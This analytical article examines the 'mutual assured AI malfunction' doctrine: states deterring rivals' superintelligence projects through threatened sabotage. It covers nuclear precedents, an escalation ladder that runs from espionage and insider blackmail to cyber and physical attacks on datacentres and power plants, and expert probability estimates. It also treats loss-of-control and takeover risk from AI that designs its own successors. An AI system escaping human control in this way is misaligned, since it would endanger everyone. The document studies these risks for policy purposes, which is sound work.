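# Deterrence by sabotage and the premise that no state would accept a rival's superintelligence monopoly

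## Deterrence, preventive attack and the fear of a superintelligence monopoly

Deterrence by sabotage is a proposed way to keep any one state from gaining sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Governments would stand ready to disable a rival's AI project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by missile, and this threat would discourage anyone from seeking sole control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

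The proposal depends on the intolerability premise, the claim that every state capable of interfering would rather risk conflict than accept another state's monopoly on superintelligence. "Monopoly" here means either sole possession of superintelligence or a lead large enough to have the same effect. Most of the proposal's vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy, and the idea of using force while a rival is still weak is as old as the atomic bomb.

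### How a lead in AI might become a monopoly

The fear of a monopoly starts with the automation of AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. In their example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times, which nominally equals the labour of a million researchers. Progress would speed up by much less, because experiments still need chips and take time. They assume a tenfold speedup overall, enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year.

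A small lead might then matter a great deal. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another when it begins a recursion that makes its progress ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same starting point six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old rate, so the gap in capability is ten times what it was. Whether the gap lasts depends on the returns to research. If improvement soon levels off, the follower starts its own recursion and closes most of the distance. If each generation of AI speeds up the next, the distance grows, and in the extreme case the result is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Hendrycks and colleagues think that even without an explosion the leader might stay ahead for years, or indefinitely.

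A state that leads in AI research must still build, test and deploy whatever its AI designs, and in the meantime a rival with nuclear missiles can threaten to devastate it. Writers on the subject therefore use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position so strong that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could mount significant resistance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outcome a strategic monopoly and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its adversaries by other means but cannot neutralise their nuclear forces. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure in one blow would give subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require something more, such as sensors that reveal submerged submarines, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that works.

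The paper presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. A government that doubts AI could ever expose its submarines has less reason to regard a rival's superintelligence as fatal, though it might still fear falling far behind economically or losing a conventional war. The leading country could also lose control of its own AI, with consequences for everyone, and rivals may fear that as much as they fear domination.

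### How deterrence works

Deterring a government means persuading it not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Suppose a government values a prize at *B* and thinks that trying for it brings a probability *p* of winning it and a probability *q* of suffering a loss *C*. If the government is neutral toward risk, it will hold back when *pB* is less than *qC*.

Deterrence by punishment raises *q* or *C* by threatening costs after the attempt, such as sanctions or nuclear retaliation. Deterrence by denial lowers *p* by making the attempt unlikely to succeed, as when a defender fortifies a border. A threat to sabotage an AI project is mainly a threat of denial, because successful sabotage keeps the rival from getting what it sought. It becomes partly a threat of punishment when the saboteur also attacks targets unrelated to AI.

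This simple condition assumes that a government loses nothing by holding back. But a government may believe that if it waits, its rival will reach superintelligence first. If it expects to lose *L* by waiting, it will hold back only when *pB* is less than *qC* − *L*, and if *L* is large enough, no realistic threat will deter it. The fear of a rival's monopoly that makes a government willing to sabotage others can therefore also make it harder to deter.

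Threats also have to be believable. The target must think that the defender can and would carry out the threat, and that complying will keep it safe, since otherwise it has no reason to comply. Governments try to convey all this with red lines, which are thresholds that they say or imply will trigger a response. A red line works best when both sides can see whether anyone has crossed it. That is easier with tanks rolling over a border than with a company handing its research over to its own AI systems, which may happen without any outward sign.

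An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mild to severe, with espionage, for example, near the bottom and bombing near the top. It helps a government choose a proportionate response and judge how far its opponent means to go. The danger is that two governments may rank the same act differently, so that what one side means as a limited warning looks to the other like the start of a war.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the purest form of deterrence by punishment. If two nuclear powers keep all their missiles in known, unprotected places, whichever fires first can destroy the other's arsenal and escape retaliation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. If they keep some of the missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find, an attacker can still devastate the other country, but the submarines will survive and devastate the attacker in return. Strategists call this ability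 to retaliate after the worst possible attack a secure second strike. When both sides have it, neither gains by going first, and neither needs to launch in haste for fear of losing its weapons on the ground.

Defences can be dangerous, because a missile shield that could stop a weakened retaliation would make a first strike attractive again. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the superpowers came to protect their shared vulnerability on purpose, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted such shields. AI that could find submarines or intercept missiles alarms strategists for the same reason, since it would remove the ability to retaliate on which the balance depends.

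MAD discourages states from using nuclear weapons, but it does not stop a rival from acquiring them. A state might try to do that with a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a future shift in power. The target may have no plans to strike, unlike the target of a pre-emptive attack, which is about to. The case for prevention is that war now, on good terms, is better than war or submission later on bad ones. But a government acting preventively has weaker evidence than one that can point to missiles being fuelled, because it must rely on a forecast of what its rival will be able to do and a guess about what the rival will then want.

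Sabotaging an unfinished AI project is prevention in this sense, because a datacentre in the middle of a training run poses no immediate threat. The attacker has to predict how capable the finished system will be, how quickly its owner could use it to gain power, and how much of the danger would remain after the attack.

### Earlier proposals to use force

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was reasoning in this way within days of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) noted that only the United States could make the weapon and that this would not last. He preferred an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and control over all uranium, but thought neither Washington nor Moscow would agree to it. As a less desirable alternative, he described the United States using its temporary superiority to force disarmament on every country outside a close alliance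 with it. He thought any wars this required would be brief and end in American victory, but feared that respect for international justice would hold Washington back. He hoped that a single power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace over the whole globe, and he was ready to see a country other than his own hold such a monopoly.

Over the next three years Russell pressed for a Western alliance that would threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Scholars have argued ever since about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an unconditional call to attack from a call to attack only if the Soviets refused terms, and also asks whether Russell expected them to refuse. Perkins finds no unconditional call in the more than a dozen public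 statements Russell made on Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. In a December 1947 speech, Russell was still inclined to think that the Soviets would give in. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise sees a conditional threat meant to prevent war. But Blitz also quotes an October 1945 article in which Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union held out after time for reflection, war would be justifiable, and "A casus belli would not be difficult to find."

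Russell's 1948 letter to Walter Marseille is much grimmer. He repeated the proposal for an ultimatum and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected Soviet armies to overrun Western Europe, and the first atomic bombs to fall there because Russia would be out of reach. He thought war worth while even so. His one concession was on timing. Military strategists had told him that the West would be better placed in a few years, and that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb. The case for waiting depended on this forecast of a rival's secret programme, which proved wrong when the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, less than sixteen months after he wrote.

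Russell proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union could satisfy by accepting inspection, and he had never opposed all wars, so Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in citing him as a pacifist who proposed preventive nuclear strikes to thwart the Soviet Union's rise. He is still an example of a serious thinker who judged a nuclear-armed Soviet Union to be worse than a catastrophic war. Others in the same situation disagreed. Albert Einstein shared Russell's goal of world government but, as Blitz recounts, wanted to invite the Soviets to join and to go ahead without them if they declined.

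In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed force for a different reason. In TIME magazine, he called for the world to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to cap the power that any training system may draw, and to track every GPU sold, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Vice quoted the passage in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*.

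The Vice headline is easy to misread. Yudkowsky was proposing conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, and he later said so explicitly. He thought the allied countries should be willing to bomb such a datacentre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and might retaliate, and that they should announce this well in advance so that nobody started a war by misjudging them. His reason was that he believed any sufficiently powerful AI built under present conditions would kill everyone, whichever country built it, so an American project would be as much a target as a Chinese one.

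The following year, by contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. Its report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), called for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which gives an order priority over others. Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), described the goal as being the first to achieve AGI.

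Hendrycks and colleagues treat this recommendation as the leading example of a monopoly strategy. They describe a desert compound full of top researchers, with the stated goal of building superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly, and argue that China would not sit idle while the compound was built. In its recommendation, the commission does not mention a compound, and it writes of "U.S. AGI leadership" rather than monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues' reading has some basis, though, because the commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence. The commission also expects whichever country leads in key technologies to tip the balance of power in its favour.

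The commission also warns that Chinese success in these technologies could erode deterrence in the Pacific. It treats a Chinese lead as a threat but an American lead as the goal. Russell made a similar distinction when he accepted the idea of American supremacy and preferred war to Soviet power. Only Yudkowsky's objection applies to every possible winner. For deterrence by sabotage, it matters whether everyone who could act finds any monopoly intolerable or only one held by someone else, because a government that objects only to its rival's monopoly may keep seeking its own, and its allies may decide to help.

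## The 2025 proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues present deterrence as the part of a national security strategy that deals with a superpower's bid for superintelligence. The strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and weaponisable AI away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

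### The argument step by step

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives the shortest version of the argument. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it could undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, it could undermine every state's security, including its own. Rivals are in danger either way, so they would probably threaten to sabotage the project or do so, and the threat alone could be enough to deter such projects.

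A rival does not have to know which of these outcomes will occur to estimate its loss. Suppose it thinks the builder has a probability *k* of keeping control, and it expects to lose *D* if the builder dominates it and *A* if there is an accident. Its expected loss from letting the project finish is *kD* + (1 − *k*)*A*. If *D* and *A* are both enormous, so is the expected loss, whatever the value of *k*. For a close ally of the builder, *D* may be small, and its expected loss then depends almost entirely on how likely an accident seems.

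The fear of domination comes from what a controlled superintelligence could do, whatever its owner intends. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the doctrine in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, six months after it was proposed. They mention missile defences and cyberweapons, but they are more concerned with speed than with any particular weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

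In a March 2025 interview for the Lawfare podcast, published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks addressed the objection that there may be no such breakthroughs left to find. He said that a government that is relaxed about a rival's superintelligence is betting that extra intelligence will bring little more destabilising technology, and he did not expect people to accept that bet.

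The fear of an accident centres on intelligence recursion, because AI systems would design their successors with very little human supervision. Hendrycks pointed out in the interview that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think developers might lose control of this process. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the allies of a country that began a recursion would have good reason to worry. An ally might therefore welcome American dominance but object to pursuing it through recursion, the quickest route.

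Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI systems can help make smarter ones. They think no government can stake its security on the companies being wrong. That seems right, though a company's plans are better evidence of what it will attempt than of how well the attempt will work.

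For deterrence to work, rivals must be able to act on their fear. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals have many ways to do so, because AI projects are large, conspicuous and fairly easy to disrupt. A state seeking a monopoly must therefore assume that someone will disable its project before it is finished, so it does not try. They say this requires no treaty, only that states recognise their situation, and they expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

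The argument rests on two inferences, one from what rivals would fear to what they would do, and another from their actions to the builder's response. Either could fail separately. A government might dread a rival's project but be unwilling to attack a nuclear power, or it might attack and find that the rival starts again. The first inference depends on the intolerability premise.

In the TIME essay *A COLD WAR MODEL FOR AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) used the early nuclear age to make the case to general readers. They recalled that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years before Soviet scientists caught up, and that MAD grew out of the resulting balance. This history shows how a monopoly can give way to deterrence, but the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by building its own bomb, whereas the new doctrine requires disabling the rival's programme.

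### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare deterrence with three strategies others have proposed. Under a hands-off strategy, the government would not require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Companies could sell chips to any buyer, including China, and publish the weights of their best models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Supporters argue that restrictions would slow American companies down and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as no strategy at all for national security. Hendrycks said in the interview that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure favour the attacker, so giving everyone the same tools would not leave everyone equally safe.

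Hendrycks and Khoja are more sympathetic to the aims of a moratorium, under which states would stop AI development now or when tests reveal a hazardous ability, such as hacking. They object that armed forces want exactly those abilities. A government that suspects its rival of continuing in secret will continue too, and an unverifiable treaty will not reassure it. The doctrine would also amount to a moratorium on some kinds of AI research, so the disagreement is mainly over enforcement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

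Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang most want to replace the monopoly strategy. They mention a cooperative version, an international consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, but think it has attracted less interest from policymakers than the "Manhattan Project" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. Hendrycks argued in an interview that nobody could repeat the original Manhattan Project's secrecy, because satellites would detect a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also thought that competition with China had become too close for Washington to count on a substantial lead. The project would therefore alarm China well before it could protect the United States.

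This last objection assumes that no state would accept a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. If China would accept an American monopoly, or felt too weak or too unsure to interfere, a Manhattan Project might succeed, and the remaining argument against it would be the risk of an accident.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They arrange a state's options on a ladder that starts with espionage. Spying does no damage to the project, but every higher step depends on it, because a government has to know where a project is and how far it has progressed before it can decide whether to interfere.

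The next step in escalation is covert sabotage. Hackers, or insiders recruited or blackmailed by a foreign government, would slow the work or make it produce a disappointing AI. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. AI training is unpredictable even without interference, so the owners might attribute a failure to bad luck.

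If that is not enough, a state could turn to overt cyberattacks that disrupt a datacentre or its electricity supply. The next step up is physical attacks on datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that some leaders might consider these if everything else had failed, but that they are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks said in the interview that disabling the neighbouring power plant would be enough. The highest level is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs an existing escalation ladder for conventional or nuclear conflict.

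Covert sabotage is the safest option for the attacker, since a victim that suspects nothing will not retaliate. But that victim has also received no warning and may try again. An overt attack makes it clear that somebody objects, but leads to a public confrontation. A state that wants to delay a project may therefore choose a different option from one that wants to frighten the project's owner into giving up.

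### Why protecting a large project is hard

If a state could make its project safe from attack, it could ignore the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most obvious method, building underground, since no existing defence can reliably protect a surface datacentre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground and replacing its chips when better ones came out would both be serious engineering problems. The project would still depend on power plants and employees that a rival could reach, and the rival could also act during construction.

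Secrecy is no easier. In the interview, Hendrycks called American AI "basically an open book" and thought that a single flaw in the messaging software the companies use would let China read almost everything. He said that a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals. He thought Beijing could put pressure on them through their families, though he was not accusing them of spying. In his view, the companies would lose much of their workforce if they dismissed these researchers or required everyone to hold a security clearance. He expected it would take many years to build security good enough to keep out a superpower.

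Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply chain for AI hardware for months or years. Their most important point is that a company would fall behind in the race while it spent the time and effort needed to fix all these vulnerabilities.

All of this makes a good case that protection would be slow and expensive, but a government that starts early and accepts the delay might still manage it. The argument is strongest while progress depends on a few enormous datacentres. Much of the detail concerns American companies. Hendrycks thought China hardly needed to improve its espionage, but that the United States should get better at spying on foreign projects and develop cyberattacks against datacentres and the power plants that serve them. If American projects are easier to disable than Chinese ones, the vulnerability is not yet fully mutual, and the United States has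 more to lose than China from leaving things as they are.

### Keeping the standoff stable

States that stand ready to sabotage each other could easily slide into war, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to reduce that risk. Governments would first have to agree on the escalation ladder, or at least make clear how they understand it, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and know that the other knows. Under the proposal, states would also build up their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that no leader has to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. They would also keep large numbers of AI chips away from reckless regimes and extremists, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

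"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large datacentres far from cities. The idea comes from the nuclear age, when the superpowers put missile silos in remote places and strategists argued for aiming at military bases instead of populations. Hendrycks explained that the same reasoning applies to electricity. An attack on a datacentre's power plant stops the AI project, but if the plant also supplies a city, the attack harms everyone who lives there and gives their government a much stronger reason to retaliate.

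*Superintelligence Strategy* makes its most unusual recommendation when it advises states not to harden their AI projects against attack. This advice draws on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state that fortifies its datacentres, like one that builds a missile shield, may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance, and its rivals may attack before the fortifications are complete.

As the parallel with MAD suggests, purely defensive measures can frighten an opponent. But under MAD, each side's population stays exposed so that both sides are afraid to attack, whereas an exposed datacentre makes an attack easier. The attacker need not fear losing its own country as long as the victim limits its response. A government that follows the advice therefore has to trust its rivals to hold back while its project stays within the agreed limits, and to judge correctly whether it has.

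Inspections would make that judgement easier. Most datacentres run ordinary services for consumers and businesses, and a rival that could not tell these from a dangerous project might attack the wrong datacentre or all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand access, so they do not have to rely on spies alone. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations.

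Human inspectors would see trade secrets and might pass them on, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out the inspections. An AI inspector would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the owner was keeping to the rules. They admit that this is speculative. They also raise the possibility of joint off-switches, which would give rival states an agreed way to halt a project without attacking it. With inspections and shared controls, the arrangement would resemble an arms control treaty more than a standoff.

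Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want the standoff to last for ever. In their conclusion, they imagine AI making countries richer, leaders seeing more to gain from trade than from conflict, and tensions easing. States might then develop superintelligence together through a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated agreement to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier much the same, and said that this joint development would come much later.

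Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to find superintelligence intolerable if a rival builds it in a hurry and controls it alone. They think the same governments could accept it on other terms, so sabotage would serve partly as a way to bargain over those terms.

### The September 2025 restatement

The paper's name for the doctrine invites a comparison with MAD, and its conclusion warns that a state seeking a monopoly will face a "retaliatory" response. Many critics asked whether AI sabotage met the conditions that make nuclear retaliation work. Hendrycks and Khoja answered in an essay that this was the wrong test. When they released it, Khoja, who does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety, suggested that it perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original paper had.

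In the restatement, Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a doctrine of pre-emption rather than retaliation. Under MAD, a state fires its missiles because it has been attacked, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, even if nobody has attacked. They say the closest comparison is American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They keep MAD as a teaching aid, and Hendrycks had similarly said in the March interview that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD.

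Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it. A state must know whom to punish before it can retaliate, but it can be deterred from starting a superintelligence project just by believing that somebody will probably wreck it. Their restatement does rely on communication elsewhere, though. They want states to use escalating interventions to show their growing discomfort, and say that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage will show that a rival has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can do that only if the victim realises that it was an attack and can tell what provoked it.

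"Pre-emption" is a generous word for an attack on an unfinished project, and the 2025 paper itself used the term "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja justify "pre-emption" on the grounds that states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as security officials come to understand it, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

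Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement. They write that sabotage would clearly be warranted if this were happening in a rival country. They reject "AGI" as a red line because the term is too vague to shape anyone's expectations. They otherwise accept some ambiguity and expect governments to clarify their limits through continuing talks.

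The restatement also depends less on deterrence working than the original argument did. The 2025 paper described a world in which no state dares to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect the threat to deter such attempts, but say it would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. It would also have to divert money from research to protection, and if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, that would confirm its hostile intentions to its rivals.

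That last inference is doubtful. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to protect its datacentres whether or not it wants to dominate anyone, so fortification is weak evidence of its intentions. The broader change also makes the doctrine harder to test, because restraint would count as successful deterrence and sabotage of a state that went ahead would count as the predicted response. The clearest evidence against it would be a capable state that sees a rival nearing a monopoly and does nothing.

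MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably.

### A prediction and a recommendation

The doctrine's descriptive claim is that capable states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence. Its normative claim is that states should keep such sabotage possible and manage the situation carefully, for example by leaving their projects exposed and opening them to inspection.

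Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM from the situation they expect without any cooperation more clearly than the paper did. They call that situation a "default regime of unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments act on poor information, and they hope to turn it into MAIM. They can therefore argue that many complaints about the doctrine are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, because the danger of a premature or mistaken attack would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

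The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* states that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, but within weeks Hendrycks, a co-author, made a weaker claim, telling Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later". He did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet, and expected governments to reach the same conclusions once AI had become more prominent and more of their officials believed that it would soon be very powerful. These statements are compatible if "already" refers to what states are able to do and "later" to what they will want to do. But deterrence requires both, because a state is not deterred by a rival that could wreck its project but has never thought of doing so.

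Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A government might believe that China will sabotage any American bid for superintelligence and conclude that it should bury its datacentres as soon as possible. Another might doubt that states would resort to sabotage if left to themselves, but still think they should agree to it to enforce limits on AI.

The recommendation still relies on the prediction. It is much easier to ask a country to leave its most valuable industry open to attack if the attack would succeed anyway. The advice against hardening makes sense only if hardening would do some good, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that large projects cannot be protected. The two are compatible if protection is possible but slow, because a state that begins to fortify gives its rivals a warning and time to act on it. In that case, the vulnerability that the doctrine describes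 is partly a choice by the leading states, and will last only as long as they refrain from fortifying their projects.

### What the authors have done since

Hendrycks has remained the doctrine's main defender, but he now also worries about the people who build AI. In the March 2025 interview, he treated the personalities at AI companies as a distraction because competition largely determined what the companies did. But in September 2026, he warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks 2026) that utilitarians at these companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. If he is right, other countries have another reason to fear a recursion, because the people running it may accept dangers that nobody else would.

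Schmidt has continued to describe the American lead as small. ZN.UA's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, a Ukrainian news report, gives his view that China is only about half a year behind the United States in AI and that export restrictions have failed to stop it. A gap that small makes an American monopoly look less likely on present trends, but it would not reassure anyone who expects a recursion to turn a lead of months into one of years.

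Wang now runs one of the projects that the doctrine is about. In June 2025, three months after the paper appeared, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made him its chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman 2026) traces the lab back to a phone call between Wang and Mark Zuckerberg. The move does not in itself contradict the paper, which called for the United States to compete in AI and objected to bids for a monopoly. But a company that tried to fully automate its own research would be approaching the line that Hendrycks and Khoja say should provoke sabotage.

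Wang has since warned publicly about that line. On 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, he posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and said after a public backlash that "this path is not inevitable".

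Wang's fear of losing control is the one he and his co-authors described in 2025, but he emphasised a different remedy. In the remarks Lichtenberg quotes, Wang appeals to leaders' judgement rather than the threat of sabotage. His examples are Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months and Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to self-improving AI.

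## What the intolerability premise claims, and how likely experts judge it to be

A government could share all the fears in *Superintelligence Strategy* and still decide not to attack. Deterrence by sabotage works only if the government believes four things: that a rival is close to superintelligence, that sole possession would let the rival disempower it, that the rival would do so, and that being disempowered would be worse than risking war.

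### What a government would have to believe

Chinese leaders could reject any one of these beliefs without rejecting the others. They might think that present methods will never lead to superintelligence and see an American project as an expensive mistake. They might expect the project to succeed but trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. They might think they would be defenseless but still not expect an American attack, because the United States would gain little by conquering China. Or they might fear that the United States would use superintelligence against them but consider war with a nuclear power more likely to ruin them.

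Moderate doubts about each step compound quickly. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project will succeed with probability *s*, that success would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage with probability *d*, and that the rival would then use that advantage against the government with probability *u*. If being dominated would mean a loss of *D*, the government's expected loss is *sduD*. Sabotage removes only a fraction *r* of this danger, since the rival may rebuild, and it carries a probability *w* of a war with a loss of *W*. Leaving accidents aside, sabotage makes sense only when *rsduD* is greater than *wW*.

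If *s*, *d* and *u* are all 0.7, their product is about 0.34. If sabotage would halve the danger, and the government considers war and domination equally bad, it should attack only when the risk of war is below about 17%. A government in this position might approve a covert cyberattack but not a missile strike. A government that considers losing its sovereignty far worse than war would accept a much higher risk of war.

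Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the doctrine requires a state to know that a rival is about to dominate it and to be willing to risk war. They doubt that both conditions will hold. Governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at datacentres as unacceptable, so attitudes would have to change a great deal for the doctrine to work. Leaders would also need to be very confident in a theory about a technology that nobody has yet built.

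"Intolerable" can also describe attitudes of very different strength. A government that merely dislikes a rival's monopoly may only say so. A government that opposes it will spend money and effort to prevent it, for instance by funding its own laboratories, stealing designs or pressing for a treaty. Only a government that thinks the matter worth fighting over will accept a serious risk of war, and the doctrine depends on such governments.

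States oppose many things their rivals do, such as building aircraft carriers, without using force to stop them. An angry speech about American AI supremacy is therefore weak evidence for the premise. A crash programme to catch up may even count against it, because a government that expects to catch up has less reason to attack.

### Loss of control and domination

States that fear a loss of control over superintelligence behave differently from states that fear domination by a rival, because loss of control threatens everyone, including the builder, while domination threatens only those outside the winning side.

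A government that fears domination can protect itself without fighting by catching up, stealing the rival's model, joining the rival's alliance or seeking guarantees about how the rival will use its power. None of these helps if the danger is that the builder loses control of its AI. A second hurried project adds a second source of that danger, and the builder's good intentions matter little if it will not be in charge. A government that takes this danger seriously ought to object to its own crash programme as well. But it may find the builder easier to persuade, since the builder faces the same danger and could slow down for its own sake.

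Only the fear of domination is specific to monopoly, because it depends on one side having a superintelligence that the others lack. The fear of losing control applies just as well to a superintelligence that five countries build together in a hurry. An official who warns about rogue AI has given a reason to oppose an intelligence recursion anywhere, but has not said whether preventing a safe American superintelligence would be worth a war.

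### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) reviewed the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI) deterrence and gave numerical estimates. It divided the doctrine into three claims, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the potential saboteur. Delaney noted that Russia might have even more reason to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

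He first claims that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. He argues that chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, leaving plenty of room for recursive self-improvement to widen a small lead. He also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely. China would therefore have time to react if the transition to superintelligence took months or years, though a much faster one might take it by surprise. If the transition were much slower, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage.

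Against the claim, Delaney points out that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise China's nuclear weapons. He also thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Even excellent spies can only report what a project is doing, and it is much harder to predict how its results would change the balance of power. He gives the first claim about a 70% chance of being true.

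The second claim is that China, expecting this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney's list of possible attacks adds the assassination of researchers and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure to the 2025 paper's escalation ladder. The main argument for this claim is that governments value their sovereignty above almost everything else, and the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its interests. Washington would find it hard to make a credible promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce the promise once it had a decisive advantage. Delaney suggests that Washington could build a ban on overthrowing foreign governments into the AI, but thinks it may be unwilling to limit itself that much.

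Even an overwhelmingly strong United States might prefer to leave China alone. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that ensures victory from one that allows victory with almost no losses. Confronting China could disrupt trade and divert resources from an economic boom, and if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, they could destroy American cities.

China also has strong reasons not to attack. It may expect fierce retaliation. It also seems to have no long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as conventionally armed, so Washington might mistake a limited strike for a nuclear one. Chinese leaders may also trust their own companies to stay close behind, which would make an attack unnecessary. Delaney puts the probability of the second claim at about 60%.

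The third claim is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. But the United States might continue its AI development in underground or widely dispersed datacentres, or it might dismiss China's threats as a bluff after many earlier "final warnings" that had little effect. He puts the probability of this claim at about 60% too.

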